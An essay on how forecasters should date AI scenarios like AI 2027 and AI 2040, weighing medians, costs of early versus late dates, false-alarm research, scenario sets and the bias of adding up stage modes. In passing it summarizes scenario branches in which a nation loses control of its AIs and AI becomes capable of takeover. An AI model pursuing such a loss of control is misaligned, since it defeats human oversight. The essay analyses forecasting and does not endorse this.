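The commenter Ord addresses as Nick, who found the most likely year a bit disingenuous, thought a date in 2028–2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer. Nick expected that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would say the "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong and miss the point of the story. Nick also thought a later date would lose little urgency, because even 2030 sounds extremely soon to the general public.

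Ord had a similar worry about naming any single year. He wrote that academics may hope people will read the year as a median, but most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expected some of these complaints in 2027, and thought the wider community around the authors could lose credibility too.

A LessWrong commenter whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project said the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the commenter had objected before launch. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's official prediction and the essay *Situational Awareness* also pointed to about 2027. It would be worse if all of them turn out to be much too early, because the public may then remember several failed warnings instead of one.

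The median has an obvious appeal here, because a reader who takes the year in the title to mean "about even odds by then" will be right. The illustrative forecast from earlier, with its median in late 2028, shows what an author gains and loses by moving the date (figures rounded):

| Story has AGI arriving in | AGI really arrives before that year | During it | After it, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
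| 2027 | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| 2028 | 38% | 15% | 47% |
| 2029 | 53% | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 65% | 8% | 27% |

Moving the story from 2027 to 2030 cuts the chance that its year passes without AGI from 62% to 27%. It also raises the chance that AGI arrives before the story's year from 19% to 65%.

Credibility alone is not a reason to choose the median over a later date, because there is still nearly an even chance that the predicted events won't have happened by the median year. To reduce that chance to 10%, an author would have to set the story in 2034, or in 2085 on Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding. Few people would change their plans because of a story set in 2085.

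Boaz, a LessWrong commenter, doubted that dating the scenario a year or two later would matter. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against the authors. If AI hasn't advanced that far, "AI 2029" would not have helped. This seems right for the extreme cases, but a later title does help if AI still looks ordinary at the end of 2027 and becomes transformative within the next two years. In the illustrative forecast, AGI has a 27% chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029, although in many of those futures people would already see it coming by the end of 2027.

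### Telling an early path on purpose

Nick called for "a bit of timeline conservatism" from people in prominent positions. Linch answered that prudence could equally mean warning people about serious risks that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. An example in Ord's essay supports this. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk, even though the volcano probably won't erupt.

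Suppose that preparing for AGI to arrive in 2027 takes 1 unit of resources and prevents a loss of 10 units if AGI arrives that year. In the illustrative forecast, AGI has a 19% chance of arriving in 2027.

- expected loss averted = 0.19 × 10 = 1.9
- cost of preparing = 1
- expected gain = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

The preparation is worth paying for at any probability above 10%, even though it will turn out to be unnecessary about four times out of five.

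This calculation supports preparing for 2028 as well as 2027, since at 15% preparing for 2028 would avert an expected loss of 1.5, which is also more than it costs. The argument for an early story therefore also needs the premise that preparation takes time. A reader can wait until next year to start preparing for 2029 but has to start now to be ready for 2027, so the early case is more urgent to hear about.

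The calculation also does not justify presenting 2027 as the expected year. A 19% chance is already enough to justify the preparation, and readers who believe the chance is much higher will overspend. Suppose the same protection cost 5. A reader who thought AGI was 90% likely to arrive in 2027 would expect to avert a loss of 9 and would buy it. At the true 19%, that reader would lose 3.1 on average.

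Preparing too heavily for an early date could mean giving up work that takes years to produce results, such as a PhD, a new research field or a book. Ord once thought he might have too little time to write another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its value.

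Another commenter under his essay thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and expected early arrival to be riskier, but also easier to plan for because less would have changed. They also thought work aimed at an early arrival would mostly remain useful if AI came later, and that preparing for a late arrival would help less if AI came early. If so, the example above understates the value of preparing, because it treats preparation as worthless after 2027.

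Ord agreed that governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thought that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly, and might even be betting on early arrival. A scenario with an early date is therefore more useful to a government department with no plan than to an AI safety researcher who already plans only for early arrival.

### What the choice depends on

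Authors can disagree about the date while agreeing on the forecast, because they may disagree about which error is worse. Suppose readers prepare for whatever date the story gives. Every year by which the story is later than the real arrival costs *a*, because people are caught unprepared. Every year by which it is too early costs *b*, in wasted effort and lost trust. The date with the lowest expected cost is then a percentile of the forecast:

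- best percentile = b / (a + b)

| Relative cost of the two errors | Best percentile | Date in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A year too late is four times as bad as a year too early | 20th | January 2027 |
| Both are equally bad | 50th | Late 2028 |
| A year too early is twice as bad as a year too late | 67th | Early 2030 |

An author with this forecast could defend early 2027 if they thought a date that was too late was about four times as bad as one that was too early. They could defend Nick's 2030 if they thought too early was twice as bad as too late. Lifland's lower limit, the 15th percentile, corresponds to treating too late as nearly six times as bad as too early.

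The model is crude, since lost trust probably doesn't build up evenly year by year, and some readers will prepare for a range of dates whatever date the story uses. But it shows that the disagreement is about *a* and *b*, which a better forecast of AI wouldn't settle. Research on false alarms is relevant to *b*.

### Does a missed date damage credibility?

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers have had many chances to look for a "cry wolf" effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reviews the older work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes and reports that much of it found no such effect. Later studies have produced conflicting results.

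Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Holding other factors constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. These increases are large, but the study didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

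Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action (B = −0.020, p = 0.003). If the coefficient is per percentage point, as its size suggests, a false-alarm rate ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet people didn't seem to notice the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. The researchers urged significant caution in interpreting the result.

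A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. These results call for some caution because the share of false alarms averaged about 87%, and was 100% for about 30% of participants, so the study mostly compared unreliable warnings with even less reliable ones. Some forecasters in the region remain convinced of the effect. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a Birmingham forecaster named Spann had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011.

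An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control the number of false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one by LeClerc and Joslyn. Participants received advice on when to salt icy roads, with virtual earnings at stake. At the normal level, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. Nine more false alarms made participants trust the advice less and earn less, although the researchers called false alarms a "subtle" factor. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

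These studies suggest that false alarms probably damage trust, but less than the fable implies. They don't support setting a story very late to avoid every risk of a quiet year, especially since missing a real event also does harm. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time had effects of about equal size on casualties, and doubted that forecasters could save lives by trading one off against the other.

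All this concerns people who receive many short-range warnings, whereas a scenario's readers may see one date pass, years after they read it. A closer parallel is Iben Browning's prediction of an earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 3 December 1990. Browning, a business consultant and self-described climatologist, based it on a theory about the pull of the moon. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, reproduces a newspaper advertisement for videos in which he put the chance at 50-50. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that some people left town for the week despite those odds, and that by one account more than 100 television trucks came to the area.

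No earthquake struck on the date Browning predicted, but the Encyclopedia of Arkansas credits him with bringing more earthquake awareness and disaster preparation to the region. So a missed date can still lead to some useful preparation, even when the prediction had no sound basis. But the encyclopedia gives this judgement in one sentence, without figures, and doesn't address whether residents trusted the next earthquake warning less.

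People's reactions may also depend on whether they think the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, some respondents described a justified alert for something that didn't happen, while others described a mistake or even a lie. Authors who published a later median alongside their early date have a better claim to the first description, provided readers saw the median.

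### Does a late date encourage delay?

The evidence on *a* is thinner. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalled that before ChatGPT people with "long timelines" saw no sign of AGI within 30 years and thought it was too early to work on it. Advocates of an early story fear this kind of delay. But "short timelines" then meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held them concluded that they should start at once, even though the dates they expected were much further away than a story set in 2030 is now.

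Another commenter under Ord's essay had noticed almost no research reports that asked how to solve problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) if AI came soon. If that impression is right, planners tend to assume they have time, and a vivid story set early could make them check that assumption. But a story set in 2030 might do this as well as one set in 2027, because most planners would also find 2030 uncomfortably soon.

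Urgency can also backfire. One participant in the discussion under *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that timelines cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence for the risk. An early date seems more likely to cause both problems, because it is more alarming and easier to dispute.

### Judging the choice in hindsight

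In April 2025, a story set in 2030 would have fallen between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI. By that November both medians had moved later, so the same story would have looked well timed or even a little early. A year later, the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Kokotajlo concluded, in a comment Zvi quoted, that the intelligence explosion would come "in 2027 after all". A story set in 2030 would now look late to the group.

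Those reversals came from changing forecasts, but the outcome won't settle which forecast was better either. Suppose a reader in April 2025 trusts two forecasters equally. One holds the illustrative forecast, which gives AGI a 38% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the other, a sceptic, gives it 4%. If AGI arrives by then, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to about 90%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to about 39%, because the first forecaster also thought AGI would probably not arrive by then.

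The fall is much larger if the reader misunderstood the claim. Someone who thought the first forecaster was 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2027 would drop to about 9%. Much of the loss of credibility from a missed date may therefore come from how readers understood the date, which an author can influence without changing it.

A predicted date can prove correct by chance and mislead people about the method behind it. In 1990, seismologists worried that an earthquake might happen to strike on the day Browning had predicted. One of them, Thomas Heaton, told the Los Angeles Times that he would then "never get anything done for months". The coincidence would have prolonged the debate over a method they had already tried to debunk. Likewise, even if AGI arrives in 2027, the authors could still have overstated the chance of that in April 2025.

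Judging the choice of date is even harder, because it depends on how readers would have reacted to other dates, and nobody will observe what governments would have done after reading the same story set in 2030.

Getting through 2027 without AGI would also be a poor reason to stop preparing. The illustrative forecast gives AGI a 23% chance of arriving in 2027 if it hasn't arrived before then, and a 25% chance of arriving in 2028 if it still hasn't. An uneventful 2027 should reduce trust in the forecast somewhat, but if the forecast is about right, the danger is no smaller in 2028. Zvi similarly argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

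## The case for several scenarios or no headline year

A plan with a fallback has to allow for more than one arrival date, but a single dated scenario gives only one. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord proposes that people stop looking for a representative year and asks how they should plan if they take the whole range of possible dates seriously.

### Planning for the whole range

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years away.

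Ord gives two reasons for a range this wide. First, well-informed people disagree by decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people have misread the evidence. Second, most of the forecasters have wide distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AGI but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

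The second reason seems stronger because Kokotajlo's own distribution is wide, regardless of what other forecasters think. The gap between Amodei and Erdil comes partly from definitions, since they were forecasting different things, and a reader with grounds for trusting one of them more doesn't have to split the difference.

Ord imagines explaining that distribution to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but still summarizes it much better than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years.

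An author also can't turn a 2027 scenario into a 2035 one just by moving the dates, because the world will have changed in the meantime. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects the same president, mostly the same companies and technology as today, and something like the events of *AI 2027*. By 2035 the US will be two presidential terms further on. China may have built a strong chip industry in response to US export controls, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may have turned the public against AI.

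If AI comes late, policies tailored to today's companies and governments are worth less, and slow projects are worth more. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He wants the people working on AI risk to collectively spread their efforts over the range of possible dates, though he doesn't expect each person to prepare for every date.

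Ord recommends a spread of work rather than a set of scenarios, but the same reasoning counts against giving readers one year to plan around. A single number is hard to avoid, even for him. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a 2026 podcast interview, lists discarding the error bars on forecasts as a common mistake, but it also lists among his views that transformative AI is "likely a decade away".

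### Contrasting futures without a ranking

Business planners have used sets of scenarios for half a century. Pierre Wack led this work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s and described it in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Before the oil shock of October 1973, his team had given managers contrasting scenarios for the oil market, including one with a sharp rise in prices. Wack thought ordinary forecasts were dangerous because they were often right while the world stayed much the same, but failed when it changed, which was when managers most needed a warning.

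Paul Schoemaker, a business academic, set out a similar method in *Sloan Management Review* in 1995. The planner separates fairly certain trends from uncertainties, picks the uncertainties that matter most, and combines their possible outcomes into a few internally consistent scenarios. Managers can then test a strategy against each one.

Planners in this tradition often decline to say which scenario is most likely. They want a strategy that does tolerably well in all of them, and a manager who hears that one has a 50% chance may plan only for that one. The probabilities would also be hard to interpret, because a handful of detailed stories doesn't cover every possibility.

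Wack also warned that when three scenarios differ along only one dimension, such as price, managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. If three stories put AGI in 2027, 2030 and 2035 and differed in little else, readers would probably treat 2030 as the forecast.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each has two endings. The scenarios still differ in speed, but each includes an explanation of why progress is fast or slow.

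The year in the title of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* is how far ahead the scenarios look, not when some milestone arrives, so the title wouldn't be wrong if 2030 passed without one. The office, which advises the UK government, says officials have used its earlier set of scenarios to stress-test policies.

Central banks use both scenarios and probability distributions. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches as complementary but separate. Scenarios can add an explanation. In a set of economic scenarios in Brookings' *Could the Fed replace the dot plot with scenarios?*, each departs from the baseline for a stated reason, such as a large fall in asset prices. AI forecasters can likewise put a delay, such as a chip shortage, in its own scenario instead of complicating the main one.

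### A slower story by one of the same authors

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he planned to publish scenarios across the range of his uncertainty. That month Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a slower scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), as a personal post. He wrote it on three Sundays and called it his mainline scenario.

In Dean's story, AI companies spend 2026 to 2028 competing for users, whose feedback they need as training data. By late 2028 the top four earn about 1% of world GDP from AI. In the early 2030s unemployment reaches 7–8%, AI becomes the top social issue, and China learns to mass-produce the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. The superhuman coder arrives in 2032, and the story then splits according to how fast AI improves. In the fast branch, superintelligence follows within months, and the US wins the race but eventually loses control of its AIs.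 In the slow branch, superintelligence would by default take about 18 months, which gives China time to use its lead in robots and manufacturing, and China keeps control of its AIs.

Dean warns readers not to conclude that China is better at controlling AI, because the endings differ mainly due to takeoff speed. His story supports Ord's point about later worlds, because the five extra years give time for a Chinese chip industry, a robot workforce and a public backlash, which largely decide what happens.

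Dean also marked places where he had changed his mind. He had written China's chipmaking progress as his 50th percentile, for example, but after talking to experts he put it nearer his 30th. Readers can learn from notes like this how likely the author thinks a particular step is, which they can't learn from a year in the title.

### The two dates in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published its next full scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI matches top human experts by 2035, and the world pauses there for several years before resuming a careful move to superintelligence in 2040. *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although the authors do intend the effects they describe as predictions of what would happen if the plan were carried out.

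In the post announcing their scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that its title year, 2040, is when superintelligence arrives after the delay. They wrote that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without action by the two governments. The title year therefore describes the path they recommend, not what they expected by default.

The length of the delay comes mostly from reasoning about the treaty. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that moving too fast risks dangerous AI, but moving too slowly is also risky. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its computing power might reach an intelligence explosion, although the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so small laboratories could eventually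 train dangerous systems that inspectors would struggle to find. The plan therefore has to finish within a decade or two.

The year in *AI 2040*'s title belongs to Plan A, a path that its authors think is unlikely. Hamamoto's guide for business readers, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), reports that they put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, against 25–50% for a race at nearly full speed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported the scenario as a call to delay superintelligence, but at least one reader thought 2040 meant that the group had postponed its forecast.

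The default date of 2030 is closer to an ordinary forecast. In the foreword, the authors write that they are uncertain how much time remains but need a concrete timeline to write a concrete scenario. According to Hamamoto, when the project began, lead author Thomas Larsen gave roughly even odds that progress would be at least as fast as a 2030 date implies. The group wanted its scenarios to span its uncertainty about timing. As with *AI 2027*, forecasts had moved by the time the group published.

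| Whose date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, without the treaty | Full automation of AI research | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland's median, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

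The milestones are close but not identical. The default date roughly matched Lifland's forecast in the summer of 2026 but was more than a year later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said on the scenario's website that things would probably go somewhat faster. *AI 2027* had been earlier than both of their forecasts. The two scenarios therefore sample different parts of the group's uncertainty, as intended, but the titles exaggerate the gap, since 2027 and 2040 are thirteen years apart and the default dates are three.

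The default date is also slightly ambiguous, because the foreword gives 2030 as the date for the automation of AI research, while the announcement gives it as the date for superintelligence. Both can be right only if the two happen in the same year.

The group's November forecast created a bigger problem. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, it will come two years before the treaty meant to prevent a reckless race, and a government following the story's calendar would start negotiating too late. The group partly guarded against this by writing that it wanted something like Plan A soon and that smarter-than-human AI would probably arrive within 1 to 10 years. But for a recommendation, a condition such as "before AI research is automated" is safer than a year.

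### Dating events from a milestone

An author could date a whole story this way, with chapters such as "year one after coding is automated". Readers could then apply their own forecast of when that happens, and an uneventful 2027 would not make the story obsolete.

Parts of existing scenarios already measure time from an AI milestone instead of relying on calendar years. Lifland compared the plans in *AI 2040* by counting from the automation of coding to the first AI capable of taking over. Hamamoto gives his medians as about one year in a full-speed race and six years under Plan A. Dean likewise measures the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in different branches. One branch of *AI 2040*, in which the leading US company slows down only briefly, refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The calendar years no longer match, so the old ending makes sense only as a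 sequence of events that follows the automation of research.

None of these is a complete story without calendar years. The two years in the title of Clymer's "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" run from publication, so the title implies a calendar date and goes out of date just as "AI 2027" does.

A scenario can date events relative to the start of the crucial period instead of by calendar year. This separates the question of when the period starts from the question of how long it lasts. Suppose an author thinks there is a 19% chance that the period starts in a particular year and a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the start. If the two are independent, a scenario with calendar dates has about a 6% chance (0.19 × 0.30) of getting both right, while one with relative dates has a 30% chance of being right because it specifies only the second.

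The start date and the speed of the later steps aren't independent, though. As Lifland argued on AXRP, an early start is evidence that the later steps will be quick. The supply of chips also keeps growing. Kokotajlo said of Plan A, in Rodriguez and Cox's interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that if the treaty collapsed, companies would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and it would go faster than if they had never stopped. "Year one" would therefore unfold differently in 2035 than in 2027, and the politics would be different too.

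People may also disagree about when year one begins. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan for walking through it, but the mist thickens gradually, so they can't say exactly when they entered. METR and Anthropic's staff have already given very different estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and a company might automate coding without telling anyone. Readers also couldn't tell from the story alone whether to start preparing now. An author who uses relative dates therefore still needs to publish a forecast for the milestone, but it can be a range in the introduction.

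Leaving the year out of the title is a much smaller step. The 2026 scenario could have been called just "Plan A", without "2040" in front, and its events would have stayed the same.

### The price of a set, and what readers do with it

Writing several full scenarios takes a lot of time. Kokotajlo and colleagues spent most of their time for a year on *AI 2040*, and when considering another scenario they noted that "these megaprojects take so much time". One Astral Codex Ten reader wanted to know how Plan A should change if AI's self-improvement stalled, but acknowledged that this would mean even more work for the group.

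The extra stories don't all have to be that long. Dean wrote his in three days, although he admitted that his research was thin and his endings weak. Other people can write them too, and Kokotajlo and colleagues offered thousands of dollars in prizes when they invited people to debate and counter *AI 2027*. Branches take even less work because they share an opening. But the two endings of *AI 2027* and the five plans in *AI 2040* split only after the early dates are fixed, so they show different responses to AI but little of what an earlier or later arrival would look like.

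A second story can add a lot. If a story counts as close enough when AGI arrives in its year or the year before or after, a story set in 2027 has about a 51% chance of being close enough in the illustrative forecast. With a second story set in 2030, the chance that at least one is close enough rises to about 77%. A third, set in 2035, raises it only to about 83%. The gains are smaller from the start for someone with a distribution as wide as Ord's. On a rough fit, even three well-placed stories would cover less than half of that range.

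Readers may still remember only one story. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance, while the 2032 story was a forum post. For much of the time these scenarios have existed, most of the public has known only *AI 2027*. Publishing the stories together would help, but experiments are needed to test whether people who read several scenarios give weight to all of them.

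When a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, readers can mistake one of them for the forecast, as happened in climate research. Around 2011, modellers published four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100 so that researchers could run their models on the same inputs, but they did not say how likely each pathway was. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the top of what modellers projected for a world without climate policy, yet many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", as though it were the expected outcome.

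Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 had become increasingly implausible, partly because it required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They wanted researchers to label it as an unlikely worst case and use more plausible pathways alongside it, rather than abandon it. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, and that the pathway remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the projected match depended on high emissions from land use, while expected fossil fuel emissions were well below the pathway.

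The two sides were partly discussing different periods, and a pathway can be a good stress test without being a good forecast. But the original modellers didn't say how likely each pathway was, so readers ranked the pathways themselves, and many put an extreme case in the middle. Ord worries about something similar with AI dates. He expects that ministers who hear a wide range will believe whichever date they prefer.

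AI forecasters can avoid this more easily than the climate modellers could, because many of them already publish a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. An author who published one story set in 2027 and another set in 2030 could print beside each the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year, so readers wouldn't have to guess which one was early.

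## Whether a path built from likely steps is the most likely path

Printing the chance of arrival beside a story would show readers how early its date is, but not how likely the rest of the story is. In the footnote about their "mode" in AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors applied the word to the scenario without saying whether they meant only the date. The meaning of "mode" is much less clear for a story that also contains a theft, an arms race and several generations of AI than for a date alone.

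This led to a small dispute in an online discussion of how the scenario compared with events so far. One participant described *AI 2027* as faster than even its authors' mode. Lifland replied that the authors had called it faster than their median, and that it was close to most of their modes, which were generally around 2027 or 2028. Another commenter objected to the word "mode". This commenter had heard that the authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and argued that a story written this way will usually finish before even the forecaster's most likely date.

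In his 2021 story *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained that he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He and his colleagues also wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again.

### Adding up likely durations

The commenter's argument is about how long each step takes. As with a single date, there is a limit to how much faster than expected a step can be, but it can be far slower. Over several steps, the delays will probably outweigh the time saved. This would be true even for a forecaster without the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

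Suppose a project has four consecutive stages. Their lengths are independent, and each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 months and a sigma of 0.8. The most likely length of one stage is 6 × exp(−0.64), or about 3.2 months. An author who gives every stage its most likely length will have the project finish after about 12.7 months.

The total has no exact formula, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation treats it as a single lognormal with the same mean and variance:

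- mean of the total = 4 × 6 × exp(0.32) ≈ 33.1 months
- sigma² of the total = ln(1 + (exp(0.64) − 1)/4) ≈ 0.202
- median of the total = 33.1 × exp(−0.202/2) ≈ 29.9 months
- mode of the total = 29.9 × exp(−0.202) ≈ 24.4 months

These should be within about a month of the true values.

| Estimate for the whole project | Length | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely lengths of the stages, added up | 12.7 months | About 2% |
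| Most likely length of the whole | About 24 months | About 31% |
| Median length of the whole | About 30 months | 50% |

The commenter is therefore right about this kind of project. Adding up the modes gives about half the most likely total. Adding up the medians gives 24 months, which is also less than the median total.

Because the four stages are independent, the 12.7-month version, with 3.2 months for each stage, is the most likely combination of lengths if we measure them in months. But as with the project plan that allows for no setbacks, the most likely path doesn't end on the most likely date. The most likely total is 24 months, almost a year longer, because far more combinations of lengths add up to it.

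The inputs to the group's own timelines model show how large the error could be. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled six of the gaps between their chosen tests and a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases or working without outside feedback. They gave each gap a lognormal distribution, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's medians for the six add up to about two years, but the modes implied by his ranges add up to about four months because the ranges are wide. His median for working without feedback, for example, was 6 months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, which puts the mode at about two weeks.

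Lifland and Jurkovic's program drew a length for every gap, added the lengths, adjusted for AI speeding up research, and repeated this many times. They could then read the most likely year and the median off the distribution of totals. In Lifland's April 2025 version of this model, the median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and the most likely year was 2027. That forecast may have had other errors, but its most likely year did not come from adding up modes, the mistake the commenter described.

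Nor did the date in the story, which came from Kokotajlo's own view of when AGI would arrive.

### When the stages move together

The commenter had allowed for one exception, that particular correlations between the steps might remove the bias. Lifland and Jurkovic's model does include correlation. They drew the gaps so that small ones tended to occur together, reasoning that the difficulties of achieving the various capabilities are probably related.

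Correlation makes a large difference to the four-stage project. The first two rows of the table use the same approximation as before, except for the 2%. The correlation is between the logarithms of the stage lengths.

| Correlation between stages | Most likely total | Median total | Chance of finishing within 12.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months | 2% |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 27 months | 12% |
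| Perfect | 12.7 months | 24 months | 21% |

If the stages are perfectly correlated, one fast stage means that all of them are fast. The project then behaves like a single stage four times as long, so adding up the stages' modes gives the project's mode. At a correlation of 0.5, the sum is still off by about five months.

Correlation also affects how far apart the mode and median should be. If the future of AI consisted of sixteen independent stages like these, fast and slow ones would largely cancel out, and the mode of the total would be about 95% of the median, compared with only 53% in the single-date illustration. A forecaster whose mode is well before the median therefore seems to believe either that one very uncertain step dominates or that a shared factor could make all the steps fast or all of them slow. The latter belief fits Lifland's view that an early start would make the later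 steps quick.

We can compare those later steps in the story with a published forecast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and simulated what came next without increasing the computing power used for training.

| Milestone | Median forecast | 80% interval | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
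| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best humans at AI research, though not necessarily at everything else. The story reaches the first two milestones within about a month of their medians, so it does not look like a series of modes. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped the team decide how to space these milestones.

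In the scenario, superintelligence arrives four months before the group's median forecast for it. By the group's numbers, a world that automates coding in March 2027 would probably not have superintelligence by that December. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval, but even if 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman coder, it was not necessarily the most likely year for superintelligence.

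### Choosing the likeliest branch each time

Choosing the most likely next event at every step can also lead an author away from the most likely story, regardless of how long the events take.

Suppose a government will either leave the leading AI company alone or take it over, and the author gives the first a 55% chance. If the government leaves the company alone, the most likely of several outcomes has a 40% chance. If it takes the company over, one outcome has a 90% chance.

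- left alone, then the likeliest result = 0.55 × 0.40 = 22%
- taken over, then the likeliest result = 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5%

The step-by-step author writes the first story because 55% is more than 45%, although the second is almost twice as likely. Someone in the online discussion compared this to generating text with a language model by always choosing the most probable next word. This method doesn't reliably produce the most probable sentence, because a likely word can be followed by many possible continuations, none of them very likely.

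To avoid the mistake, an author has to know where each branch leads before choosing one. Starting again after a full draft probably helped Kokotajlo and colleagues see this, as did about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might unfold. But neither method systematically compares whole stories, and Lifland said the team mostly did not calculate such probabilities explicitly.

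Looking ahead also carries a risk, because an author who knows where every branch goes can more easily bend the story towards a favourite. Kokotajlo wrote forwards in 2021 because most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach one. The team wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* partly by working backwards. AI Futures Project says it was the harder of the two endings to write, because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult starting point. Whatever "mode" means for the story, it can only apply to the race ending and the events before the split.

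### Why the most likely path can be a strange one

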